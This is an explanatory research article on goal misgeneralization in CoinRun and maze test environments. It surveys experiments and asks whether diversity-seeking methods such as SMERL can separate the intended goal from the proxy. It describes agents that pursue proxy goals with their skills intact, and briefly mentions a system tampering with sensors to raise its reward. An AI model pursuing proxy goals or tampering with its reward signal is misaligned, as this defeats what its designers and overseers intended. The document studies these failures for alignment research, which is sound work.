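# Recovering both the intended and the proxy goal in CoinRun and similar test environments

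## Why does a coin that never moves leave the goal ambiguous?

CoinRun is a simple video game that researchers use to train and test artificial agents. A character starts at the left end of a level, gets past monsters and pits, and finishes by taking a coin at the right end. The game has become a standard example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns to play well but, when someone moves the coin, heads just as skillfully for the wrong place. As long as the coin never moves, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so nothing in the agent's training shows which goal the designer intended.

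Reinforcement learning, the method used to train such agents, works by trial and error. At each step, the *agent* (here a neural network) receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a number called the *reward*. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's vocabulary, defines a *policy* as the rule an agent uses to choose actions. An *episode* is one complete run, which in CoinRun means one attempt at one level. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over an episode. The reward is the only feedback, so the agent is never told which action would have been right or what the reward is for.

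*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to study a different problem, that agents memorise the levels they practise on. A program generates each level from one of 2³² seed numbers, so the researchers could train an agent on one set of levels (the *training levels*) and then score it, without further learning, on levels it had never seen (the *test levels*). Their first agents overfitted badly with fewer than about 4,000 training levels. Touching a fixed or moving obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward and always gives the same amount. The episode ends when the character dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps. A very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps.

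Most later experiments use the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of 16 games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). The agent sees a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels and picks one of 15 actions. The generator varies the scenery, the number and type of platform sections, the crates, and the kind and position of the obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the far right. The test levels come from the same generator, so an agent that ignored the coin and simply ran right could get a perfect score on the original generalization test.

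In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on fixed-coin levels, with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall, but tested it on random-coin levels, with the coin at a random place that the character can reach. The test was *zero-shot*, meaning that the agent had not seen any random-coin levels beforehand. The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

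### A failure with the skills intact

The *intended goal* is what the designer rewards and wants the agent to pursue everywhere. In CoinRun, it is getting the coin. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that earns the same reward in training but not elsewhere, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal.

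An agent can also fail in a new situation because its skills stop working there. In slides for the same paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a CoinRun agent whose images they corrupted by changing the contrast. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. Doing nothing would have scored about zero. People worry more about an agent pursuing the wrong goal than about one losing its skills because the competent agent can do more badly than the incompetent one.

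Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly written reward. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that is rewarded for low carbon dioxide readings and tampers with the sensors. The written reward is high, but the outcome is bad. In CoinRun the written reward is correct. On every possible level, the agent is rewarded only for getting the coin, so an agent that stands at the right-hand wall without having collected it scores zero. Shah and colleagues attribute the failure to feedback that was "underspecified" rather than incorrect.

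The definition of goal misgeneralization is less clear in borderline cases. Langosco and colleagues count a case when the reward is low and the agent's path through a level is more probable on the assumption that it is steering towards some goal than on the assumption that it is following a rule without one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) classes this as "semi-formal" because it leaves open what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, which they provisionally take to mean that a little extra training would bring out that capability. A coin halfway along a level seems to meet this condition, since an agent that can clear pits all the way to the far wall can presumably jump to the coin. A coin behind the agent meets it less clearly, because training on fixed-coin levels gives the agent little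 reason to practise running left.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, a paper from the company Aligned AI, give a compact formal version. Let $R$ be the true reward and $R'$ some other reward, and call the training environments $E$ and the test environments $E'$. Write $\pi(E)$ for the way a policy $\pi$ behaves in $E$, and $\mathrm{Best}(R, E)$ for the behaviour that earns the most expected reward there by the measure $R$; the other combinations work likewise. An agent with policy $\pi$ undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is an $R'$ such that

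$$\mathrm{Best}(R, E) \approx \mathrm{Best}(R', E) \approx \pi(E)$$

$$\mathrm{Best}(R, E') \not\approx \mathrm{Best}(R', E') \approx \pi(E')$$

In training, the agent behaves like a maximiser of $R'$, which is also how a maximiser of $R$ would behave. In the test, it still behaves like a maximiser of $R'$, but a maximiser of $R$ would now act differently. An agent that loses its skills in the test falls outside the definition, because its behaviour there matches neither maximiser. The definition leaves open how close two policies must be to satisfy "≈", but this matters little in CoinRun, where it is easy to see whether an agent is heading for the wall or the coin.

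### The same reward, row by row

We define $R$ as 1 when the agent first gets the coin and 0 otherwise, and $R'$ as 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end and 0 otherwise. The table gives both values for some possible episodes.

| Where the coin is | What the agent does | $R$: get the coin | $R'$: go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the right-hand end | Reaches the end | 1 | 1 |
| At the right-hand end | Dies or runs out of time on the way | 0 | 0 |
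| In the middle | Takes the coin, which ends the episode | 1 | 0 |
| In the middle | Jumps over the coin and reaches the end | 0 | 1 |
| Behind the agent, on a ledge it has passed | Turns back before the end and takes the coin | 1 | 0 |
| Behind the agent, on a ledge it has passed | Carries on to the end and stays there | 0 | 1 |
| Behind the agent, on a ledge it has passed | Reaches the end, then goes back for the coin | 1 | 1 |

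In the rows with the coin at the end, the two reward columns are identical, and no other kind of episode on those levels could make them differ. Suppose one designer wants an agent that gets coins and another wants one that runs to the right-hand end, and each trains on fixed-coin levels with a reward for what she wants. If they use the same network, algorithm and random numbers, every observation, action and reward will be the same in both training runs, and so will the resulting agent. On a random-coin level, that agent cannot follow the best policy for both goals.

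Training on another hundred thousand fixed-coin levels would not resolve the ambiguity, because $R$ and $R'$ agree on every possible episode in such levels. They therefore give every policy the same expected reward, so training cannot select a policy for pursuing the coin rather than the wall. This agreement between two goals throughout the training data is called *complete correlation*.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level never provides a training signal against pursuing the proxy. They also prove a result for mixtures of levels, where total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels distinguish the two goals, and training gets within ε of the best possible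 average reward. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that passes training but pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and loses a meaningful amount of true reward. With fixed-coin levels α is zero, so the condition holds even if training is perfect (ε = 0). The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but doesn't predict that training will find it.

There are also more than two candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues point out that "move towards a tall, left-facing wall" would at first sight explain their agent's behaviour too, and they needed further experiments to distinguish it from "move right". A similar ambiguity arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the task of inferring a reward from observed behaviour. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), under certain conditions every true reward has an alternative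 that is indistinguishable from it in the training environment but can take any value in situations where the deployment environment works differently. The CoinRun agent has an easier task because it receives the reward directly, but only on levels that don't distinguish between the possible goals.

If the training data don't determine what an agent does on a random-coin level, its *inductive bias* does. This is the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions sooner than others that fit equally well. Shah and colleagues add that chance also plays a part, for example through the random numbers the network starts with. The same thing happens in training without rewards. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier that learns to separate pictures of wolves on snow from pictures of foxes on grass, and may learn only to tell white from green.

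A human player would guess that the coin is the goal because she knows from other games that coins are meant to be collected. The network starts without that knowledge. Going right is also simpler in one respect, since a policy can do it without recognising coins. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learned proxies will tend to use simpler features than the intended goal, or to give reward more often. Armstrong and colleagues write that the AI selects the simplest goal compatible with the data, but this is too strong as a general law, because what is simple for a network need not be simple for a person, and it is hard to predict what will be simple for a given network. Such preferences can still be measured. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that maze agents chose largely consistently between objects they had never had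 to choose between in training, with shape usually mattering more than colour.

### The right goal, or a list to choose from

A designer would naturally want an agent that goes for the coin wherever it is. To get one from training alone, she needs either levels in which the coin moves or a learner that happens to favour coins. Adding levels works if she has thought to vary the coin's position, but Shah and colleagues say that a great many features stay fixed during any training, and that nobody can list them all beforehand. In their hypothetical example, an assistant learns to arrange a user's social life before a pandemic, when the user always meets friends in restaurants, and keeps booking restaurants after the pandemic begins.

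She could ask instead for a list of candidate goals that each fit the training data, and have someone choose from it. If the list is "get the coin" and "go right", the choice takes one bit of information and is much easier than the question she faced before training. Someone who never thought about the coin's position will know what to answer when she sees a picture of the character at the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. Armstrong and colleagues propose this kind of choice, between two pictures, for ACE, the Aligned AI algorithm meant to produce the candidates.

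Choosing between the goals is sometimes unnecessary. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that ambiguity about a reward is harmless if all the compatible rewards lead to the same outcome, as they do on fixed-coin levels. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that keeps every function that fits the training data, acts where the functions agree, and defers to a human where they do not. They warn that such an agent may be too cautious if it acts only when every function agrees. With enough candidates, at least one unusual function will conflict with almost any action.

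Where the candidate goals disagree, the old data cannot show which is right, so the ambiguity is not a defect of the learner. Franklin and colleagues use death as an example. People once defined it as the stopping of the heart, which worked well while a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always occurred together. People had to revise the definition after surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. They could not have made that revision from the records of earlier centuries, however many they had.

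Attempts to recover both goals in CoinRun try to get the learner to produce "get the coin" and "go right" as separate candidates, so that someone can pick the right one. The list of candidates must contain the intended goal and be short enough for a person to read. Ordinary training returns one policy, and running it again is a poor way to get a second with a different goal, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same misdirected behaviour across several random starts.

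## Which goals do agents learn on these test environments?

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that trains an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward from the same picture. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it turned out worse, while limiting how far each update can change the policy. Each agent trained on 100,000 fixed-coin levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics card. The coin was worth 10 points. The network had no memory, so it chose each action using only the current picture.

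The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately to measure how often the trained agent ran past the coin. They classed dying or getting stuck as a failure of skill, which they measured on levels like the ones in training. Reaching the end without the coin counted as goal misgeneralization, which they measured on levels with the coin placed at random.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores coins still runs into some, because a coin may lie on a platform it has to cross. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Suppose this happens in 30 of 100 random-coin levels. Getting 30 coins would then be no evidence that a trained agent pursues them, and getting 40 would be only weak evidence. Even the agents trained only on fixed-coin levels misgeneralized somewhat less often than the invisible-coin baseline implies,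 so seeing the coin seems to have had some effect on where they went.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm (V-MPO), a network with a memory, about 100 million training levels and ten random seeds. Their agents also ran past a coin in the middle of the level, which means the failure does not depend on PPO, the lack of a memory or having only 100,000 levels. But these agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, so they apparently got all their coins by accident.

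The two papers disagree about whether fixed-coin training leaves agents slightly attracted to the coin, and their set-ups differ in too many ways to say why. In either case, the right baseline for a coin rate is the blind agent's rate, which is well above zero.

### Right, or to the wall?

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic and the actor separately to determine whether the agent was going right or heading for the end wall, and found that the two had learned different things.

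The researchers compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels most influenced the estimates. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they warn that such maps are hard to interpret. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to being at the end of the level, where the wall is.

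To test the actor, they built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall would stop there, or come back after overshooting. The trained agent instead kept going right and passed through the wall every time it got there (n=114). In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept running right. Armstrong and colleagues describe similar behaviour in their standard agent, which ended up jumping against a solid right-hand wall.

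Fixed-coin training can produce this mismatch because the episode always ends at the coin. The agent never gets past the wall during training, so its reward never depends on what it would do there. Always moving right therefore earns as much reward in training as heading for the wall, which the critic values highly. The mismatch also makes it unsafe to infer an agent's goal from its critic. In this case, the critic would suggest that the goal is the wall, but the agent runs straight through it.

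The permeable wall test is evidence against "go to the wall", but it leaves more than one explanation, since a policy that presses right and dodges obstacles would also pass without representing any destination. The same paper's formal definition of goal misgeneralization helped little here, because the researchers could compute it only in a small grid world with paths they had scripted. In CoinRun they had to infer the goal from behaviour. In the grid world, the definition gave a probability above 0.999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, against about 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random.

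### Two goals in one maze network

The first of the other test environments is a maze in which a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed the idea in 2019. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training. When they then moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. As in CoinRun, training left it ambiguous whether the goal was an object or a place, but the place here is a particular spot instead of a direction.

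They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a square region at the corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied which goal one of these agents pursued. It had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They collected about 5,200 mazes in which the cheese was outside that region and the path to the cheese diverged from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

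The same policy pursued the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, and in a few it went to neither. A simple statistical model using three distances in the maze predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for walking distance. Straight-line distance isn't useful for navigating a maze, so this suggests that cheese attracts the agent when it is close by in the picture.

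Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network and found that, about halfway through, 11 of its 128 channels (grids of numbers that the network computes from the picture) tracked the position of the cheese. By changing a single number in one of these channels, they could often send the mouse to a spot with no cheese. This did not work for every spot, and it worked best near the mouse's usual route to the corner.

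This is encouraging for recovering both goals, because a network that often pursued the proxy already contained part of the mechanism for pursuing the intended goal. But the cheese's position varied among 25 squares in training, so this network had to learn to find cheese, at least near the corner. An agent trained with the cheese in one fixed square, or with the coin always at the wall, doesn't have that reason to learn what the object looks like.

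### Colour, shape and the random seed

In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. They placed the line at random, so the agent could not learn a fixed position as its goal. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The designer could have meant either colour or shape to be the goal, since both fit the training rewards equally well. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n=102), excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

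This figure probably overstates the preference for yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. When an agent went to the gem, it often couldn't see the line.

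They built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares in which both objects stay visible. This cut the computing time for a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and they trained more than 1,000 agents. They also needed a baseline similar to the invisible-coin one, because an agent on its way to one object stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

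The first 100 agents were all trained on the yellow line and differed only in their *random seed*, which determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and seemed to follow shape, while others chose the gem and seemed to follow colour.

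Their explanation lies in how the picture reaches the network, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. A yellow object appears in both the red grid and the green one, so an agent can learn to find it in either. Take an agent that uses the green grid, in a maze with a black background:

- It cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to prefer colour.
- A green line looks to it exactly like the line it trained on, so it chooses that over the gem and seems to prefer shape.

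An agent that uses the red grid does the reverse. Neither agent has a stable preference for "yellow" or for "line", and which grid an agent uses is arbitrary. In mazes with black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between choosing a green line and choosing a red one. An agent's choice there predicted fairly well how it chose between the gem and a red line (R² = 0.56, where 1 is perfect prediction).

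This explanation is incomplete. Agents trained on a red line can find it only in the red grid, where a yellow line and a red gem are equally bright, so by this explanation they should go to the yellow line. About half went to the gem instead, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not say why. They also found some preferences that very few training runs produced. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while keeping its skills.

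Repeating the training can therefore produce a second goal in this maze, although it seems to help little in CoinRun. It is still a poor method because the designer can't control which goal the agent learns, all the agents look equally good in training, and a rare goal may take hundreds of runs to appear.

In their newer maze, Brown and Young found that agents generally preferred shape to color, the opposite of the original result. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Neither problem with the yellow line arises in this maze, because red, blue and green each occupy a single grid and the objects are large enough to see. Which feature an agent learns to prefer still depends on the particular features available. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red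 diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Earlier training also affected what agents pursued. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds, though neither was rewarded in the second stage. The study used only one seed per agent. Brown and Young argue that the large number of different training histories makes up for this, which is reasonable for the averages but not for any individual agent.

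### Keys and chests

Matthew Barnett proposed the last of the original environments, also in 2019. The agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. They then tested it with twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless.

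The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only show what it is carrying.

In the keys-and-chests environment, the proxy goal of collecting keys is a step towards the intended goal of opening chests, while the proxy in CoinRun only happens to accompany the intended goal. Keys are also easier to learn from in one respect, because they turn up more often than rewards do. Pursuing the proxy usually does less harm than in CoinRun. An agent that collects every key and then opens every chest has only wasted time, whereas a CoinRun agent that ends up at the far wall has missed the coin. The two goals are also less correlated than on CoinRun levels with a fixed coin, where the correlation is complete. An agent that collected keys and never opened a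 chest would earn nothing in training, so the trained agent must have learned something closer to "collect all the keys, and open chests along the way".

### How much variety removes the proxy

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different shares of random-coin levels. With a 2% share, or about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, goal misgeneralization fell sharply, and larger shares reduced it further. These agents had seen random-coin levels in training, so their results are not zero-shot.

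Shah and colleagues instead varied the part of the level where the coin could appear. When they spread coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere, including in the other 80%, where it had never seen one. This 20% is a share of each level's length, not of the number of levels, so their agents encountered coins away from the wall far more often than agents trained with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels.

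It would be a mistake to take either number as a rule for other games. In the corner maze, Langosco and colleagues found that the mouse improved as the region containing the cheese grew, but went on using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the corner maze and the keys-and-chests game in 2025 as simple grid worlds, to test a remedy called minimax regret. They added a third game in which the cheese sits on a dish in training and apart from it in the test. As a comparison, they ran ordinary training with different shares of levels that separate the two goals:

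| Game | Share of separating levels at which ordinary training stopped misgeneralizing |
|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% |
| Keys and chests | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% |

Below these shares, the agents still scored well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on unusual ones. The threshold for CoinRun is unknown because Langosco and colleagues did not test any share between zero and 2%. A designer who adds a few unusual levels to the training data cannot tell from the training score whether she has added enough.

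### What a list of candidate goals would have to contain

A method that lists candidate goals has to work without those extra levels, or at least without rewards on them. The goals it would need to find differ from game to game.

| Game | Candidates that fit the training | A situation that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Get the coin; keep going right; reach the end wall | A coin behind the agent; an end wall that it can pass through |
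| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese; reach the top right corner | Cheese anywhere else |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese; reach the dish | Cheese and dish in different places |
| Yellow line | Reach a line; reach something yellow; reach whatever is bright in one colour grid | A red or green line and a yellow gem |
| Keys and chests | Open chests; collect every key, opening chests along the way | More keys than chests |

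In CoinRun, the list of goals can leave out "reach the wall" without harm, but a list of only "go right" and "reach the wall" would not help the designer because it omits the coin. A method that looks for any two policies that behave differently could still return this pair, since the permeable wall showed that the two goals differ.

Keys and chests requires a finer distinction between the two candidates. Both must open chests to earn any reward in training, and they differ only in when the agent stops collecting keys. Two policies could make the same mistake even if they look very different, for example if one clears the maze from the left and the other from the right.

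With the yellow line, choosing from the list is also harder, because a single test picture can separate two agents without showing what either has learned. Suppose the designer wants yellow things and sees one agent go to the yellow gem and another go to the red line. She picks the first, but if that agent finds objects in the green grid, it will later walk past a yellow gem to reach a green line.

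## Does training for varied behaviour separate the two goals?

One way to look for a second candidate goal is *diversity-seeking reinforcement learning*, which trains several policies to earn high reward while behaving differently from one another. Ordinary training on fixed-coin levels produces an agent that goes right, so training for variety might also produce one that goes for the coin. But policies can differ in many ways unrelated to their goals, and nothing in training on fixed-coin levels alone favours the difference the designer cares about.

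*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of this kind, called SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning), to train agents that can handle changes they never met in training. In the paper's example of walking through a forest, an agent that has memorised only the shortest path fails when that path closes, whereas a person remembers several paths and takes another.

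### How SMERL rewards variety

SMERL trains one network to act as several policies. Besides the observation, the network receives a label *z*. The program draws *z* at random from a small fixed set at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, so each value of *z* selects one policy. Training then aims at

$$\max_\theta \; I(\tau; z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_M(\pi_{\theta,z}) \ge R_M(\pi^*_M) - \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } z$$

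Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $M$ for the training environment, $\tau$ for the agent's path through an episode, and $R_M(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$. The best possible policy is $\pi^*_M$, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of reward that the designer will tolerate. The quantity to maximise is the *mutual information* between path and label,

$$I(\tau; z) = H(z) - H(z \mid \tau)$$

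where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Mutual information is the amount an observer learns about *z* by watching an episode. It is zero if all the policies behave alike, and as large as possible if every episode gives its label away.

Mutual information is hard to compute for whole paths, so SMERL works with single states. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to guess the label from the agent's current state. If $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to the true label and $p(z)$ is the probability of guessing that label blindly, the agent trains on

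$$r(s,a) + \beta \, \mathbb{1}\big[R_M(\pi_{\theta,z}) \ge R_M(\pi^*_M) - \varepsilon\big] \big(\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary reward. The last bracket is the diversity bonus, which is positive when the label can be predicted from the state better than chance, and $\beta$ is its weight. The indicator in the middle is 1 for a policy whose return is close to the optimum and 0 otherwise, so a policy that does badly at the task gets no bonus for being different. To estimate the optimum, Kumar and colleagues trained an ordinary agent with a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic. In their main experiments, $\varepsilon$ was a tenth of that agent's return.

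After training, each policy runs for one episode in the new environment, and the one with the highest reward is used from then on. This selection uses rewards from the new environment, so the test is not zero-shot.

### New obstacles, but the same task

The main experiments used three simulated running robots. One had to reach a target location and the other two had to move at a target speed. Kumar and colleagues trained five policies for each robot without disturbances. They then put an obstacle in the robot's way, briefly pushed on one of its joints, or temporarily disabled some of its motors, and increased each disturbance step by step.

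SMERL generally did as well as ordinary training or better, and its performance fell more slowly as the disturbances grew. This held even when the ordinary method also had five policies to try, so the advantage did not come only from extra attempts. Under the largest disturbances, every method failed on most tests. A cruder method that always added the diversity bonus, however badly the policy was doing, beat SMERL when one robot's motors failed. The averages cover only three training runs, and the researchers used one of the obstacle tests to help choose $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$.

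A collection of policies can help because training scores may not show the designer which policy will do best when conditions change. In one run, policy 5 was the best without any disturbance, with a return of −72. When a force of 300 units pushed on the robot, policy 5 fell to −424 and policy 1 was best at −223. At 500 units the best was policy 3, which had been the worst of the five without a disturbance.

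In all these tests the robot's task was the same as in training: to reach a target location or speed. The disturbances changed which way of running or which path worked best. A moved coin poses a different problem, because the agent can still run and jump well but has to decide where to go.

In the paper's theory, SMERL should handle a changed environment if the best policy for that environment meets two conditions. The policy must earn nearly the maximum reward in the training environment, and it must follow the same paths in both environments. A policy that always gets the coin meets the first condition, since it earns full reward on fixed-coin levels. It fails the second because its episode ends in the middle of the level when the coin is there, but it runs on to the wall when the coin is at the wall. SMERL's guarantee therefore doesn't cover random-coin levels.

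### Two routes to one coin

For example, a corridor with a coin at the right-hand end might fork near the start into an upper and a lower route, which join again halfway along. SMERL trains two policies on it, with labels 0 and 1 equally likely. Policy 0 takes the upper route and policy 1 the lower, and both get the coin every time.

An observer has one bit of uncertainty about the label before the episode and none after seeing the route. The mutual information is therefore one bit, the maximum for two equally likely labels. Both policies also earn full reward, so this solution is optimal under SMERL's objective.

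If the coin is now moved to a ledge above the place where the routes join, an agent can reach it by jumping but will not touch it by accident. Training did not determine whether either policy would jump for it. The table compares pairs of policies that all play the training level perfectly.

| First policy | Second policy | Mutual information in training | Who takes the moved coin |
|---|---|---|---|
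| Upper route, get the coin | Lower route, get the coin | 1 bit | Both |
| Upper route, go right | Lower route, go right | 1 bit | Neither |
| Upper route, get the coin | Lower route, go right | 1 bit | The first |
| Upper route, get the coin | Upper route, go right | 0 bits | The first |

The designer wants a pair with one policy for each goal. The last two rows both show such pairs, but one scores the same as pairs that cover only one goal, and the other gets the lowest possible score.

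Real CoinRun levels do not always fork, but policies can easily differ in other ways. One could hop continually while another stays on the ground when it can. SMERL's per-state bonus encourages such differences, because a policy that remains distinguishable from the others after the routes join keeps earning the bonus.

The moved coin could also distort SMERL's selection step. If the coin lay on the upper route, policy 0 would run into it and win the trial, whatever the policy's goal. Switching between the two policies from level to level could then raise the coin rate even if neither pursued coins.

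### The general argument

The example generalises from mutual information to any diversity score computed from episodes on the training levels. If two policies produce the same episodes on those levels, replacing one with the other changes neither the reward nor the score. For every policy that reaches the coin on fixed-coin levels, there is another that takes the same route there but ignores coins placed elsewhere. So if both goals have the same optimal behaviour on the training levels, a diversity score computed there does not reward separating them.

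A newer family of methods measures diversity differently, but the same argument applies. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) describes a widely used version in which each policy must earn at least a set fraction of the best return. A policy's diversity score is the squared distance between its average features and those of its nearest neighbour, where the features are measurements such as an object's position. The designer may choose the features, but on fixed-coin levels the twins have identical averages whichever features she chooses.

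*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines a *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is the best one in each state it visited in training. On fixed-coin levels, this set includes both goals, and shuffling the rewards of unvisited states never takes a reward function out of it. Requiring varied behaviour in the visited states does not constrain the rewards of unvisited states.

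The argument is about incentives, so it doesn't prove that a diverse set of policies will never contain one that seeks the coin. Such a policy might still arise in three ways.

SMERL lets each policy earn slightly less than the optimal reward so that it can behave in unusual ways. This tolerance doesn't help separate the two goals on fixed-coin levels. A policy with a 10% tolerance could stop short of the coin in one level out of ten, but it would lose the same reward under both goals.

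The tolerance matters more if a few training levels separate the goals. Suppose 2% of levels have the coin somewhere else. A policy that missed all those coins would lose only about 2% of its reward, so policies pursuing either goal would pass the threshold, and their episodes would differ on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat this kind of tolerance as a danger because it lets a single agent pursue the proxy undetected. A diversity method could in principle use it to keep a policy for each goal. But if two policies already take different routes, their mutual information is already at its maximum of one bit, and having different goals would not increase it. The designer would also still have to think of including levels with a moved coin.

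Policies that behave alike in training may behave differently in new environments, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents did when only the random seed changed. A large enough collection of policies might therefore include, by luck, one that seeks the coin.

The number of policies needed depends on how common coin-seeking policies are. If only one policy in 512 sought coins, like the rarest preferences in those mazes, five independent policies would have about a 1% chance of including one, and it would take roughly 350 for an even chance. The true rate in CoinRun is unknown, but Langosco and colleagues saw the same failure across seeds, which suggests it may be low. These figures also assume that the policies are independent, whereas SMERL's policies share one network and differ only in the label it receives, so they may well share tendencies too.

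These untrained preferences also appear to have a common structure. For each maze agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, much like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices between pairs left out of the fitting. They correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of cases, although nothing in training required such consistency. They could also predict much of an agent's behaviour in new mazes from the goals it had trained on. If features that stand out to the network largely determine what an agent pursues, policies trained on the same pictures will tend to pursue the same thing.

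Training policies to behave differently might conceivably lead them to learn different features, and so make a coin-seeking policy more likely than it would be by chance. Neither the argument above nor any experiment in these papers rules this out.

The argument no longer applies if the learner may also play random-coin levels, without receiving rewards there, and the diversity score includes those episodes. A coin-seeker and an agent that goes right produce different episodes on these levels, so the score can reward that difference.

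Training for varied behaviour can also reward many other differences. Policies can still take different routes on the new levels, where they no longer have to earn reward because none is measured. One policy could run right on these levels while the other stood still at the start. Their behaviour would be very different, yet both could still pass the test on fixed-coin levels. New levels therefore make it possible to separate the goals, but something must still steer the learner towards differences in what it pursues.

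### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published work appears to have run SMERL or a comparable method on fixed-coin CoinRun or the maze variants. The argument against using varied behaviour to recover both goals has therefore not been tested against a measured coin rate.

In a simple experiment, a researcher could train five policies on fixed-coin levels and measure each one's coin rate on random-coin levels. Each policy would need its own invisible-coin baseline, because a policy that favours high platforms may run into more coins than one that stays low.

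In the closest available experiment, Braun and colleagues trained a simulated robot to guide a rod through a maze in ten different ways. They judged variety by the rod's path and did not test for confusion between goals. A standard method explored too little of the maze, and they argue that when alternative solutions are hard to find, a set of policies can all end up doing the task the same way. They therefore searched for varied sequences of actions first, then trained policies on them. This found more routes without sacrificing reward, and in CoinRun it would presumably find more routes to the wall.

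### Varied policies and varied readings of the reward

Another approach is to vary the learner's *reading* of the reward, meaning a reward function that agrees with every reward the agent received in training. On fixed-coin levels, "get the coin" and "go right" are both readings. A reading can have many optimal policies, such as the two routes, and a policy that is optimal for it can also be optimal for many other readings.

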